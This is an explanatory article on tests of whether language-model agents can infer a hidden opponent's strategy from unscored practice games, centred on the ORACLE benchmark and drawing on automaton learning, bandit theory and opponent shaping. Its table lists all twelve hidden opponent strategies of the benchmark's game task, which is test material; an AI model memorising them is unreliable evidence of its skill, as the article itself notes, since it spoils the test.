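# Can language-model agents infer a hidden opponent's strategy from unscored practice games?

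## The two-phase test against a hidden opponent

Strategy inference is the task of working out how another player chooses its actions by playing against that player and watching what happens. Researchers have recently built tests of this skill for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one design, the model first plays one or more unscored practice games against an opponent without being told the opponent's strategy. It then plays one more game against the same opponent, and the testers score only that game.

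Because practice games are unscored, a model can try odd moves to find out how the opponent responds. A model that learns something useful this way should do better once the points count, but a model can also do well in the last game without having learned anything about the opponent.

### Rounds, games and strategies

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the terms. In each round, two players choose an action at the same time. The winner gains a point, the loser loses one, and a tie scores zero. A game is a fixed number of rounds, say eight, and the opponent starts each game with no memory of earlier ones.

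A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next action, or the odds of each action, for every possible history of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, examples include "always play rock", "play rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat", and "copy the other player's last move". A strategy can also involve chance, such as "toss a coin to choose between rock and scissors".

The best response to a strategy is the way of playing that scores the most against it. The best response to "always rock" is paper every time, which scores one point a round. The best response to the coin-tosser is rock, which wins half the time and ties the other half, for an average of half a point a round. Every way of playing averages zero against a player who picks all three actions with equal odds, so knowing that strategy doesn't help. A hidden opponent is one whose strategy the agent (here, the language model playing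 the game) can learn only by playing.

A list of the opponent's past actions covers only the path the game took, while a strategy specifies an action after every possible history. In eight rounds of rock-paper-scissors, there are 5,380,840 different histories after which a player might have to choose, and a single game reaches only eight of them. Inference is feasible only because many opponents follow short rules, and a few rounds are often enough to eliminate most of the short rules one might think of.

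Sometimes they are not enough. Suppose one opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and another opens with rock and afterwards copies the agent's previous action. Here is how each of them plays against an agent that wins every round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | paper | scissors | rock | paper | scissors |
| Cycling opponent | rock | paper | scissors | rock | paper |
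| Copying opponent | rock | paper | scissors | rock | paper |

The two records stay identical as long as the agent keeps winning. To tell the two opponents apart, the agent has to make a move that doesn't win, such as throwing rock in round 4, which ties. In round 5 the cycling opponent throws paper and the copying opponent throws rock. This experiment gives up a point in a scored game but loses nothing in a practice game, which is the best argument for having practice games. The example also shows the main problem with judging inference by points, because an agent can get a perfect score here without knowing which opponent it has beaten.

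The gap between a history and a strategy also appears in the questions researchers ask models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a prompt that lists 27 rounds of a two-action game and requests the other player's most likely policy, as a probability for each action. These probabilities fully describe a player who ignores the history, but for a player who reacts to it, they describe at most the next round.

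In that prompt, action B earns the model 7.9 or 9.6 points and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4. B is better whatever the other player does, so a model can choose well without knowing the other player's habits. A test that measures inference by points needs a game in which the right action depends on the opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### ORACLE and its 96 hidden systems

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest example of the two-phase design. It introduced a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) called ORACLE. Yin, Wu and colleagues first released the work in August 2025 and tested models from that summer, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o3. The scores are therefore out of date, but the design is still worth close study.

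ORACLE contains 96 hidden systems, which Yin and colleagues call black boxes. Each is a small program that turns an input into an output by a rule the model cannot see. They fall into six tasks: 17 pieces of code, 15 logic circuits, 21 mechanical systems, 20 encryption methods, 11 puzzles and 12 game opponents.

The encryption task shows the common pattern. In the exploration stage, the model sends any text it likes and gets the encrypted version back, for a fixed number of turns. In the evaluation stage, it has to encrypt texts it has not tried before, and it learns after each answer whether it was right. Formally, the hidden system is a function *f* from inputs to outputs. The model chooses each query based on all earlier queries and replies, and is then tested on the value of *f* at new inputs.

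The twelve game opponents make up the task called Game Strategy Inference. The hidden function is the opponent's strategy, which Yin and colleagues write as π: S → Δ(A), where S is the set of game states, A is the set of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of all ways of spreading probability over those actions. Unlike in the other five tasks, the model must end by beating the opponent, rather than stating its strategy or predicting its next action. The model's result is its score as a share of what the best strategy would earn. Yin and colleagues present this task as harder because the model must both understand the hidden system and find a way to outperform it.

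That seems right, but the extra step makes scores harder to interpret. A wrong encryption is clear evidence that the model has not grasped the cipher, whereas a poor game score could mean that the model misread the opponent, or that it read the opponent correctly but failed to work out the best response. A model can also misread the opponent and still score well, as in the table above.

A second, less discussed difference is that a model can send a cipher any text at any moment, but it cannot directly test what an opponent would do in round 6 if the model had just lost twice. It has to play rounds 1 to 5 in a way that creates that situation, and the opponent's own actions may prevent it. Experiments on an opponent are therefore slower than experiments on a cipher, and each one rules out others in the same game.

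### The prompt, step by step

Yin and colleagues give every model the same instructions, with a description of the specific game added at the end. In a short opening message, they tell the model that it is an excellent reasoner, good at guessing patterns and finding ways to win, and that it must strictly follow the output format. The main instructions follow in numbered parts.

1. **Overview.** The opponent "takes a fixed strategy in a game", and the model does not know what it is.
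2. **Goal.** There is "1 final goal", although the sentence that follows contains two: guess the opponent's strategy, and try to maximize the score.
3. **The opponent.** It hides its strategy, and the model needs to figure the strategy out in order to win.
4. **Rules.** The model learns the rules of the game and the format for its actions. If it gives an invalid action, it gets a correction. There is then an exploration phase in which "your actions will not be recorded, and your score does not matter". After that comes an evaluation phase of one final game, and the score depends on the actions in that game.
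5. **Format.** The model must not output any unrelated text.
6. **Evaluation.** When the interactions run out, the testers calculate the score.

Some of this wording could mislead a model or a human reader. All twelve opponents are "fixed" in that their rules never change, but several of the rules depend on what the agent does. A model that takes "fixed strategy" to mean "fixed sequence of actions" will look for the wrong kind of pattern. "Not recorded" applies only to the score. The whole exchange stays in the conversation, and the model can consult it during the recorded game. Practice does not change the model itself, so the text of the conversation is the only place where it keeps what it has learned.

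Parts 2 and 5 are also mismatched. The model is supposed to guess the opponent's strategy, but it can't write the guess down because any output other than an action breaks the format. The guess shows only in how the model plays.

Yin and colleagues print one complete session. The game has eight rounds, and in each round a player may load a bullet, scout to see how many bullets the opponent holds, shoot some bullets, or spend some on defence. In the exploration game, the model loads, scouts four times, shoots once, loads again and finishes with a defence. At one point it also requests the complete rules, which the program rejects as an invalid action. The opponent's first seven actions are load, load, shoot, load, shoot, load, load. In the recorded game, the opponent starts afresh and so repeats these seven actions in order. The model alternates between load and shoot. Its shots in rounds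 2, 4 and 6 all come while the opponent is loading, and it has three points after seven rounds.

The session doesn't establish whether the model inferred the strategy. It is consistent with inference, because the opponent loaded in exactly those three rounds of the practice game. But a sensible player might also try load, shoot, load, shoot with no practice at all, because one cannot shoot without loading first.

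### How much practice, and how long the games

In ORACLE's notation, "20@2" means that the model gets 20 exploration turns for practice and two attempts at each test item. For the other five tasks, the two main settings are 10@1 and 20@2, and a turn is a single query.

In Game Strategy Inference, a turn is a whole game, because one round may depend on earlier ones. The settings are therefore much smaller. 1@1 means one exploration game followed by one attempt at the recorded game, and 2@1 means two exploration games before that attempt. Yin and colleagues report no 0@1 setting for this task, which would be the recorded game without practice.

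Yin and colleagues test each opponent at four game lengths between 8 and 15 rounds, and the exploration games are as long as the recorded one. A model therefore sees between 8 and 15 of the opponent's actions before the recorded game in the 1@1 setting, and between 16 and 30 in the 2@1 setting. The program also reveals the opponent's action after every round of the recorded game, so the model has more evidence in the later rounds than it got from practice alone. Yin and colleagues discuss a stricter variant of their benchmark that deletes each test item from the conversation once the model has answered it, so that the model must rely on exploration alone. This would be straightforward for ciphers, but it is hard to see how it would work in a game, because a player needs to see the last round to respond to it.

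The length of a game can also change how the opponent plays. One of the twelve opponents loads for the first three rounds if the game is shorter than ten rounds, and for the first six otherwise. In the card game, the number of cards equals the number of rounds.

### The twelve opponents

The opponents play four games. The first is the loading and shooting game just described. The second, RPS7, is a seven-action version of rock-paper-scissors that adds fire, water, air and sponge. Each action is supposed to beat three others. The third is rock-paper-scissors with the winning rules reversed. In the fourth, Comparing Cards, both players hold cards numbered from 1 upwards. Each plays one card per round, and the higher card wins.

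The table groups the opponents by the kind of rule they follow. The last column gives the difficulty label that Yin and colleagues attach.

| Kind of rule | Opponent | What it does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | RPS7 Cycle | Goes through all seven actions in order, starting with rock | easy |
| Fixed cycle | Load Shoot Defender | Repeats load, load, defend 2, load, defend 1 | easy |
| Fixed cycle | Load Shoot Defend Attacker | Repeats load, load, shoot 2, load, shoot 1 | hard |
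| Fixed cycle | Load Shoot Defend Balance | Repeats load, load, shoot 1, defend 1 | hard |
| Random mixture | RPS7 Random | Picks rock, paper or air with equal odds | easy |
| Random mixture | Anti RPS Random | Picks rock or scissors with equal odds, under reversed rules | easy |
| Random mixture | Comparing Cards Slice | Splits its cards into four piles by size and plays each pile in random order, starting with the second-lowest | hard |
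| Reactive rule | RPS7 Beat Last | Opens with rock, then plays something that beats the agent's previous action | easy |
| Reactive rule | RPS7 Imitate Last | Opens with fire and air, then copies what the agent did two rounds earlier | easy |
| Reactive rule | RPS7 Mapping | Answers each of the agent's actions with a set reply in the next round, such as fire after rock | hard |
| Reactive rule | Comparing Cards Smart | Opens with its middle card, then works downwards or upwards depending on whether the agent's first card was lower or higher | hard |
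| Reactive rule | Load Shoot Defend Smart | Loads until the agent shoots or it holds eight bullets, then shoots two at a time until it runs short, and repeats | hard |

Five of the twelve opponents are reactive, meaning that their next action depends on what the agent did earlier. One of these, Comparing Cards Smart, reacts only once, because the order of its remaining cards is fixed after the first round. An adaptive opponent would learn about the agent and change its behaviour accordingly, but none of the twelve does this. An agent that has found an opponent's rule can therefore rely on it for the rest of the test.

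The "easy" and "hard" labels do not consistently separate fixed strategies from reactive ones. In the main text of the paper, easy opponents have a fixed strategy and hard ones a dynamic strategy, but according to the appendix, the labels also depend on the rules of the game. Two of the six hard opponents repeat a fixed cycle in a complicated game, while two of the six easy ones react to the agent in a simple game. An average over the hard opponents therefore does not measure how well models handle opponents that react. That measure requires the separate results for the five reactive opponents.

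Practice can also teach a model about the game itself, which the instructions give as one purpose of the exploration phase. The written rules leave some outcomes unclear. As printed, the rules of the seven-action game have scissors beating fire and fire beating scissors, and they give no result for scissors against air. In the printed session, the model gets zero points in rounds where the opponent shoots it while it is loading or scouting, although the appendix states that one point is deducted for a lost round. A model can learn the actual outcomes in such cases only by trying them, so some of any improvement in its score may come from knowing the rules better.

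These slips may have to do with how Yin and colleagues produced the benchmark. They described each hidden system in a paragraph of ordinary language. One language model turned the paragraph into code, a second played against the result, and a third looked for errors in the log and repaired the program. By their count, 5 of more than 110 systems were wrong, mainly in the encryption and physics tasks. That check compares the program with its description, so it might not catch a description that contradicts itself.

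### Guess, experiment, revise

Yin and colleagues base their model of inquiry on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of discovery as a cycle of three kinds of reasoning. One guesses at an explanation for an observation (abduction), works out what the guess predicts in a new situation (deduction), then checks the prediction and keeps, changes or drops the guess (induction). Yin and colleagues object that most earlier benchmarks test these steps separately, on evidence someone else has chosen, whereas ORACLE lets the model choose the evidence.

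Suppose the opponent has thrown rock, paper and scissors, and the agent guesses that it is repeating that sequence. If so, the opponent should throw rock next whatever the agent does. The agent tests this by making an unusual move, and if the sequence breaks, it looks for a rule that involves its own actions. A model gets ten or twenty queries to work out a cipher but only one or two games to work out an opponent, so it has to do most of its guessing and revising between rounds of the same game. The analogy with experimentation is weaker here than in the rest of the benchmark.

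Other designs give the model more control over how it explores. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) let the model question a hidden environment and decide when to stop and submit an answer, so the test also covers whether it knows when it has enough evidence. Yin and colleagues considered a similar design but noted that it is unclear how to rank a model that explores little and scores low against one that explores more and scores higher. *RevengeBench*, a set of 75 game-playing programs written by language models, is closer to ORACLE's game task. The learner watches a hidden program play, can run controlled experiments on it, and has to rebuild it as working code. This tests the inferred strategy itself, which the learner never has to submit in ORACLE's game task.

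Tournaments and long matches differ more fundamentally, because every game counts. Any points a player loses by trying a strange move to learn something lower its final score, which therefore reflects both how well it learns and how well it judges when learning is worth the lost points. Testers also have to infer learning from the scores. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports matches of 2,000 hands against set opponents in games such as Liar's Dice, and looks for adaptation by comparing the average reward in the first thousand hands with that in the second thousand. This comparison can largely miss adaptation within the first thousand hands, which is when the study's own programmed learning agent adapted to an exploitable opponent. With a separate practice phase, testers know in advance where to look for learning.

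The exploration phase also removes a difficulty that players face in most real contests, where they must learn about an opponent while their actions count. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two actions and no free practice, in which each action affects both the payoff and what the model can observe next. A model that does well in ORACLE's recorded game has not shown that it could manage this trade-off, because it could explore beforehand without affecting its score.

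Yin and colleagues also object to tests built on well-known games because a model may have read enough about a game to play it well from memory. They hold that a hidden rule avoids this problem, even when the model knows how such rules work. To test this, they added relevant background knowledge to the prompt and saw no consistent improvement, but they ran the experiment only on circuits and ciphers. The claim looks weaker for the game task. Cycling, copying the last move and beating the last move are among the first ideas anyone would try against a rock-paper-scissors player, and a model could guess them from general knowledge after a round or two. The paper also prints all twelve strategies in plain words, and models trained since August 2025 may have read them.

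## What exploration games can reveal about a strategy

An agent that assumed nothing about its opponent would learn very little from one or two exploration games. In eight rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a deterministic opponent's last action may depend on the agent's first seven actions, which have 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sequences. Each game shows the opponent's reply to only one of these sequences, so learning the full strategy could take 2,187 games. The amount of practice an agent needs therefore depends on which simpler rules it considers.

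In an appendix, Yin and colleagues estimate the minimum amount of play needed for several kinds of opponent. Their figures for cycles and random mixtures are sound, with some qualifications. Their figure for opponents that react to the agent is too low in general, because it leaves out the play needed to reach the situations that the agent wants to test.

### Cycles and random mixtures

Yin and colleagues say that an opponent repeating a cycle of P actions takes at least P + 1 rounds to identify, which allows for one complete cycle and one more round to confirm it. A seven-action cycle therefore takes at least eight rounds, the length of ORACLE's shortest games. This minimum assumes that the agent can recognise where the cycle ends. After rock, paper, rock, the opponent may be repeating a cycle of two or may still be partway through a cycle of four. If the agent knows only that the cycle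 has at most M actions, a theorem of Fine and Wilf on repeating sequences implies that it may need 2M − 2 rounds to be certain, or twelve rounds when M = 7.

In the two-phase design, though, the agent doesn't need to identify the cycle. Every game starts afresh and runs to the same length, so an opponent that ignores the agent and uses no chance will play the same sequence of actions each time, whatever rule produced it. The agent can look up that sequence from a single exploration game. A second one only confirms that the opponent repeats itself.

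Random opponents take longer to observe fully. If an opponent chooses evenly among three actions, the probability that it never plays a given one in ten rounds is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. The probability that at least one of the three never appears is about 5.2 per cent in ten rounds and 11.7 per cent in eight, so one short exploration game may not show an agent everything its opponent does.

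Estimating the odds of each action takes much longer than listing the actions. If the true share of an action is one third, the observed share after ten rounds will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Getting within ten points 95 per cent of the time takes about 85 rounds, and getting within five points takes about 340. According to Yin and colleagues, the number of rounds needed grows as |A| log(|A|/δ) / ε², where |A| is the number of actions, ε is the precision wanted and δ is the accepted chance of error. Their benchmark allows at most 30 rounds of practice.

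Fortunately, an agent seldom needs to know the odds that precisely, because the differences that take the most rounds to detect often affect the score least. Suppose the opponent throws rock with probability r and scissors otherwise. Throwing rock against it earns 1 − r points a round on average, and throwing paper earns 2r − 1, so paper is better when r is above two thirds. If r is 0.7, an agent would need several hundred rounds to be confident that paper is better, but wrongly choosing rock would lower its average score by only a tenth of a point per round.

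A random opponent can also look like one with a pattern. If an opponent tosses a coin to choose between rock and scissors for eight rounds, 22 of the 256 possible sequences perfectly fit a cycle of four actions or fewer, so an agent that looks for short cycles will find a false one about 9 per cent of the time. A second exploration game is a good check. If the agent makes the same moves as before, a deterministic opponent will repeat its own moves exactly, while the coin-tosser will do so once in 256 times.

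### Opponents with internal states

A finite automaton is a simple model of a reactive opponent. It has a fixed number of internal states and plays a set action in each one. Its current state and the agent's action determine its next state. For example, an opponent that copies the agent's previous throw in rock-paper-scissors is an automaton with three states, one for each throw. Whenever the agent throws rock, the opponent moves to the state that throws rock, and likewise for paper and scissors.

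Yin and colleagues estimate that an agent can identify an automaton with S states in on the order of S × |A| rounds. They treat the task as learning an automaton from membership queries, which Angluin studied along with several other types of query in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In a membership query, the learner picks a sequence of inputs and finds out how the automaton classifies it. The closest equivalent in a game is to play a sequence of moves and watch the opponent's reply.

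S × |A| is the number of arrows in the diagram. An agent that has to check every arrow separately must play about that many rounds, so the figure is a reasonable minimum when the agent knows nothing else about the opponent. But that many rounds may not be enough. Angluin's algorithm for learning automata, which the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes, also uses equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete automaton and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which it goes wrong. Hidden opponents don't answer equivalence queries, so an agent whose theory fits everything it has seen can't know whether an untried sequence of moves would refute it.

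For example, an opponent with a secret sequence might throw rock until the agent has played five particular moves in a row, and scissors from then on. It needs six states, five to track progress through the sequence and one for afterwards, so S × |A| is 18 rounds, which is less than two ten-round games. But there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, and every reply is rock until the agent completes the right one. A ten-round game contains six runs of five consecutive moves, but the last run tests nothing because the game ends before the opponent can respond to it. Each game can therefore test at most five sequences, so trying all 243 takes at least 49 games.

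Each extra move in the secret adds one state and triples the number of sequences:

| Moves in the secret | S × \|A\| (rounds) | Possible sequences | Ten-round games needed to test them all, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 27 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 81 | 14 |
| 5 | 18 | 243 | 49 |
| 6 | 21 | 729 | 183 |
| 7 | 24 | 2,187 | 729 |

Yin and colleagues also give a general information-theoretic lower bound. If there are N candidate strategies and each reply can take one of k values, the agent needs at least log N / log k replies, which is five for 243 candidates and three possible throws. The bound is correct, but an agent can approach it only when each move splits the remaining candidates into groups of similar size. Against an opponent with a secret sequence, each move rules out at most one candidate.

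In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (1995), Freund, Kearns and colleagues call such opponents combination locks. They credit the argument to Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, which used it to show that the amount of play needed to approach the best possible payoff can grow exponentially with the number of states.

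Whether a lock lowers the agent's score depends on the game. Freund and colleagues compare two games in which each player chooses 0 or 1. In penny-matching, the agent earns a point when its choice matches the opponent's. Some action always earns the point, so the agent only has to predict the opponent's choice. In contract, the agent earns a point only when both players choose 1. It earns nothing while the opponent plays 0, and it may need many rounds to steer the opponent into a state in which the opponent plays 1.

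Rock-paper-scissors is like penny-matching in this respect. The agent can beat the locked opponent described above by throwing paper every round, without knowing that a secret sequence exists. Suppose instead that the opponent throws all three actions at random and switches to constant rock only after the secret sequence. The agent then averages zero points a round until it finds the sequence, and one point a round afterwards. Freund and colleagues note that the exponential lower bound extends to penny-matching in the same way, once the opponent's states can involve chance.

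Locks are hard because one state is so difficult to reach. Freund and colleagues prove that an agent can efficiently learn to play any game almost optimally against an automaton if random play can reach all of its states reasonably soon. The opponent's actions may be random, with different odds in each state, as long as the moves between states don't involve chance. But identifying an opponent doesn't always tell an agent how to play against it. If the moves between states are random, finding even an approximately best response is computationally intractable in general, including when the agent has the automaton's full description.

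The number of states can also make an opponent look harder than it is. In a game with seven actions, ORACLE's opponent that copies the agent's action from two rounds earlier needs 49 states and 343 arrows, but an agent that thinks of the rule can check it in a few rounds. Freund and colleagues give efficient methods against opponents that might take exponentially many states to describe as automata. One such opponent, in the game contract, plays 1 only while the agent's share of successful rounds is below some threshold.

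### Strategies that play cannot tell apart

The cycling and copying opponents in rock-paper-scissors look the same as long as the agent keeps winning. The standard example of this problem comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1.

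An unconditional cooperator cooperates in every round. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the agent's previous action. Against an agent that always cooperates, both cooperate for ever, and so does grim trigger, which cooperates until the agent defects once and defects in every round after that. A thousand such games would reveal no more than one does. A single defection separates all three:

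| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Unconditional cooperator | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |

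How much a defection reveals about the opponent depends on when the agent makes it. A defection in the last round of a practice game reveals nothing, because the opponent has no chance to reply, and one in the second-to-last round can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger.

An agent can score many more points if it can tell an unconditional cooperator from tit-for-tat or grim trigger. In a ten-round game, the best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect throughout, which scores 40 points. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, defecting throughout scores only 22, and the best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which scores 31.

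A similar problem arises with ORACLE's opponent that keeps loading until the agent shoots. If an agent never shoots in an eight-round practice game, it will see eight loads and can't distinguish this opponent from one that always loads.

An agent doesn't always need to resolve such ambiguities. In ORACLE's card game, one opponent plays its remaining cards in descending or ascending order, depending on the agent's first card. Yin and colleagues put the minimum number of exploration games for this opponent at one, although one game can show only one of the two orders and so can't identify the whole strategy. Their minimum is roughly right for scoring, because the agent can open the recorded game with the same card and will know every card that follows.

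Repeating the exact moves from a practice game works against any opponent that uses no chance, however complicated its rule, because the opponent will repeat its replies. The agent can also use hindsight to improve its last move, since no reply follows it. Changing an earlier move is riskier because the opponent's later actions may change too, and predicting them requires some idea of the rule.

### Why restarting the opponent matters

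In a scored game, testing an opponent can limit the agent's score for the rest of the game. Suppose the agent defects in round 1 of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to test its opponent. Against tit-for-tat, it can restore mutual cooperation by cooperating in round 2, and it finishes with 30 points, one short of the best possible total. Against grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection, it can earn at most 22, nine short of the best possible total.

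Chakraborty and Stone use grim trigger and the unconditional cooperator to argue that no learner can play optimally against every opponent of a given memory size unless it can restart play. The agent has to defect to tell the two apart, but if the opponent is grim trigger, it will never cooperate again. With an exploration game, the agent can defect in practice, see how the opponent responds, and then play the same opponent again with the history reset.

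The restart need not be literal. Chakraborty and Stone consider an agent that meets a series of opponents drawn from the same population, such as an auctioneer who sells one item after another to a pool of bidders. Each sale begins with no history, but the auctioneer keeps the experience from earlier sales. This works as a restart only to the extent that the bidders behave alike.

Less dramatic opponents can also make exploration irreversible. Freund and colleagues describe one that plays contract and rewards past sacrifices. A sacrifice is a round in which the opponent played 1 and the agent gave up the point by playing 0. The opponent has a hidden list of gaps, and it plays 1 only if the agent made a sacrifice exactly that many rounds ago for at least one gap on the list. An agent that always takes the available point soon has no sacrifices recent enough to count, and it never earns another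 point. Their algorithm finds the first two gaps and guarantees at least half the best possible payoff. It could earn more if it knew the whole list, but they see no clear way to find the rest without risking a recent history with no sacrifices in it. An agent that could restart the game could take that risk.

Starting each game from the same state also lets the agent know where the opponent begins. In the middle of a long match, an agent may not know which state the opponent is in, and so can't tell which arrow it is testing. Without restarts, learning algorithms solve this with a homing sequence, a series of moves whose replies reveal the opponent's final state regardless of where it began.

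However, frequent restarts increase the number of rounds needed to find an opponent's secret sequence. In one long match, the agent can overlap its five-move runs without repeating any, which lets it test all 243 sequences in 248 rounds, including one last round to see the final reply. With ten-round games, it needs at least 49 games, or 490 rounds, because it has to build a five-move run from scratch after each restart.

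### Exploring to learn and playing to win

Because practice games are unscored, an agent can experiment in them without lowering its score. Mathematicians have studied when an agent should do this in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines, or arms, with different unknown average payouts, and chooses one to play in each round.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, distinguish two ways of judging the player. Cumulative regret is how much less the player earns over all rounds than it would by always playing the best arm. Simple regret depends only on the arm the player recommends at the end, and is the gap between that arm's average payout and the best arm's. In one of their examples, a trial with severely ill patients, every wrong treatment does harm, so cumulative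 regret matters. In another, a company testing several formulas for a skin cream cares only about the one it ends up selling. An exploration game is like the skin-cream trial, while a tournament in which every game counts is like the medical one.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the two goals conflict. Suppose a method guarantees that cumulative regret after n rounds grows no faster than some function ε(n). Then for any three or more arms that pay either 0 or 1, with different averages all below 1, there is some ordering of the arms for which the expected simple regret is at least

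(Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The less the player is willing to lose during exploration, the higher this floor. The reason is intuitive. A player who wants to avoid losses soon abandons arms that look bad, and the best arm may look bad at first through bad luck.

Good methods for minimising cumulative regret keep it to the order of ln n over n rounds, and as a result their simple regret falls no faster than a power of n. If the player instead tries all the arms equally often and recommends the one with the highest average, simple regret falls exponentially. With three arms, two of which pay on average half a point less than the best, Bubeck and colleagues' upper bound on simple regret under equal sampling is about 0.08 points after 30 rounds and 0.007 after 60. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and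 Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, a 2012 survey, also concludes that minimising simple regret calls for different algorithms. One of them, Successive Rejects, drops the arm with the lowest average after each phase of play.

These results apply only partly to exploration games, because the theorem is informative mainly when n is large, and one or two games is a small n. Bubeck and colleagues show that for small or moderate n, a method designed for low cumulative regret can also have lower simple regret.

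In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, the agent sees the opponent's throw and can work out what each of its own actions would have earned, whereas a player in a bandit problem sees only the payout of the arm it chose. If the opponent doesn't react to the agent's moves, the agent learns as much from winning moves as from any others.

Experiments are useful because some opponents are reactive, so the agent's own moves determine which part of the strategy it sees. One ORACLE opponent has a set reply to each of seven actions. An agent that plays every action once in rounds 1 to 7 has seen all seven replies by round 8, so a single short game is just long enough. An agent that keeps repeating whichever action seems to be winning will see fewer. Since the agent doesn't know at the start whether its opponent reacts, it makes sense to use at least part of the practice to try moves it would avoid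 in a scored game.

In the 1990s, David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch studied how to choose such moves. Their 1996 paper, *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, describes an agent that models its opponent as a finite automaton, infers the automaton from the opponent's observed behaviour, and computes the best strategy against it. If the model wrongly predicts that an untried action will do badly, an agent that relies only on the model will never try that action and so never discover the error. Their 1997 paper, *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, therefore adds an exploration strategy, which significantly improved the agent's results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

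Carmel and Markovitch (1998) replaced the single opponent model with a distribution over several, so that the agent tracks its uncertainty. The agent values each action both for its long-run payoff and for what it would reveal about the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, this lookahead method beat the other exploration methods they tried.

Unscored practice lets an agent test its opponent without losing points. Suppose the agent knows that its opponent is either an unconditional cooperator, with probability p, or grim trigger. In a ten-round scored game, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 31 points against either. Defecting at once and adapting to the reply earns 40 against the cooperator and 22 against grim trigger, so it has the higher expected score only if p is above one half. If the agent runs this test in an exploration game first, it can then earn 40 against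 the cooperator or 31 against grim trigger. At p = ½, this raises its expected score from 31 to 35.5. Even if p is only 10 per cent, the test is worth making in an exploration game, though it would lower the expected score in a scored one.

Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm doesn't require a list of candidates. It assumes that the opponent will do whatever is best for the agent in any situation the agent hasn't yet seen. This draws the agent towards unfamiliar situations until it has learned what really happens there.

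One visit to each situation is enough against opponents that don't use chance. Against those that do, the algorithm waited for at least 20 visits before acting on a changed estimate. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that remembers only the last round can face nine different situations, so 20 visits to each would take 180 rounds, six times the most practice that ORACLE allows. An agent with so little data has to rely on good guesses about which rules are likely.

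### When the opponent learns too

All of this assumes that the opponent follows the same strategy in the recorded game as in practice, which an adaptive opponent may not do. One example is an opponent that uses fictitious play, a classic learning rule that counts the agent's actions and plays the best response to their frequencies so far. If the opponent erases its counts after every game, it still has a fixed strategy in the sense used here, because the history of the current game determines what it does. The strategy has a long memory, but exploration games reveal it in the usual way.

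If the counts carry over, practice changes how the opponent plays the recorded game. Suppose the agent throws rock in all eight rounds of an exploration game. The opponent will then open the recorded game with paper and keep throwing it for at least four rounds, while the agent wins with scissors. The agent gains from practice mainly because its practice moves skewed the counts. If it had practiced its real plan instead, it would have revealed that plan to the opponent.

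Language-model agents can learn to exploit an opponent that learns between games. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents, a learner and a shaper, to play repeated games of 20 rounds. Both were built on a small open model, Gemma 2 2B. The learner updated its parameters after every game. The shaper updated only after a series of five games, so its training rewarded it for changing the learner's play to its advantage. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes.

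When both agents were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper instead steered its opponent towards behaviour the shaper could exploit, and did the same in two other competitive games, matching pennies and chicken. But it needed 200 to 300 cycles of training to learn this, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model could work out from a few practice games how an unfamiliar opponent learns.

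To predict an adaptive opponent, the agent has to identify its learning rule as well as its current behaviour, and can no longer repeat an experiment under the same conditions. The exploration games and the recorded game become one long game whose first part is unscored. A grim-trigger opponent that remembered earlier games would respond to a single defection in a practice game by defecting throughout the recorded game. That defection would reduce the most the agent could earn over ten rounds from 31 points to 20.

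## How exploration changed scores in experiments

Yin and colleagues tested 19 models on ORACLE's game task in July and August 2025, with one exploration game and with two, and describe the average improvement from the second game as negligible. The leading model gained more. Its score rose from 79 to 83 per cent of the best possible score on the six easy opponents, and from 35 to 52 per cent on four of the six hard opponents.

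Yin and colleagues started with 32 models, counting versions with and without extended thinking separately, and kept the 19 that scored above 80 per cent on an entrance test. The test consisted of a piece of code, a cipher and a mechanical system, but no game. They ran OpenAI's reasoning models at medium effort, left out o3-pro because of its cost, and did not test agents with added software for planning or memory.

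### What the second game added

The average scores come from few games. Each model played each opponent at four game lengths, so an average over six opponents covers 24 recorded games, and an average over four opponents covers 16. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they did no statistical analysis.

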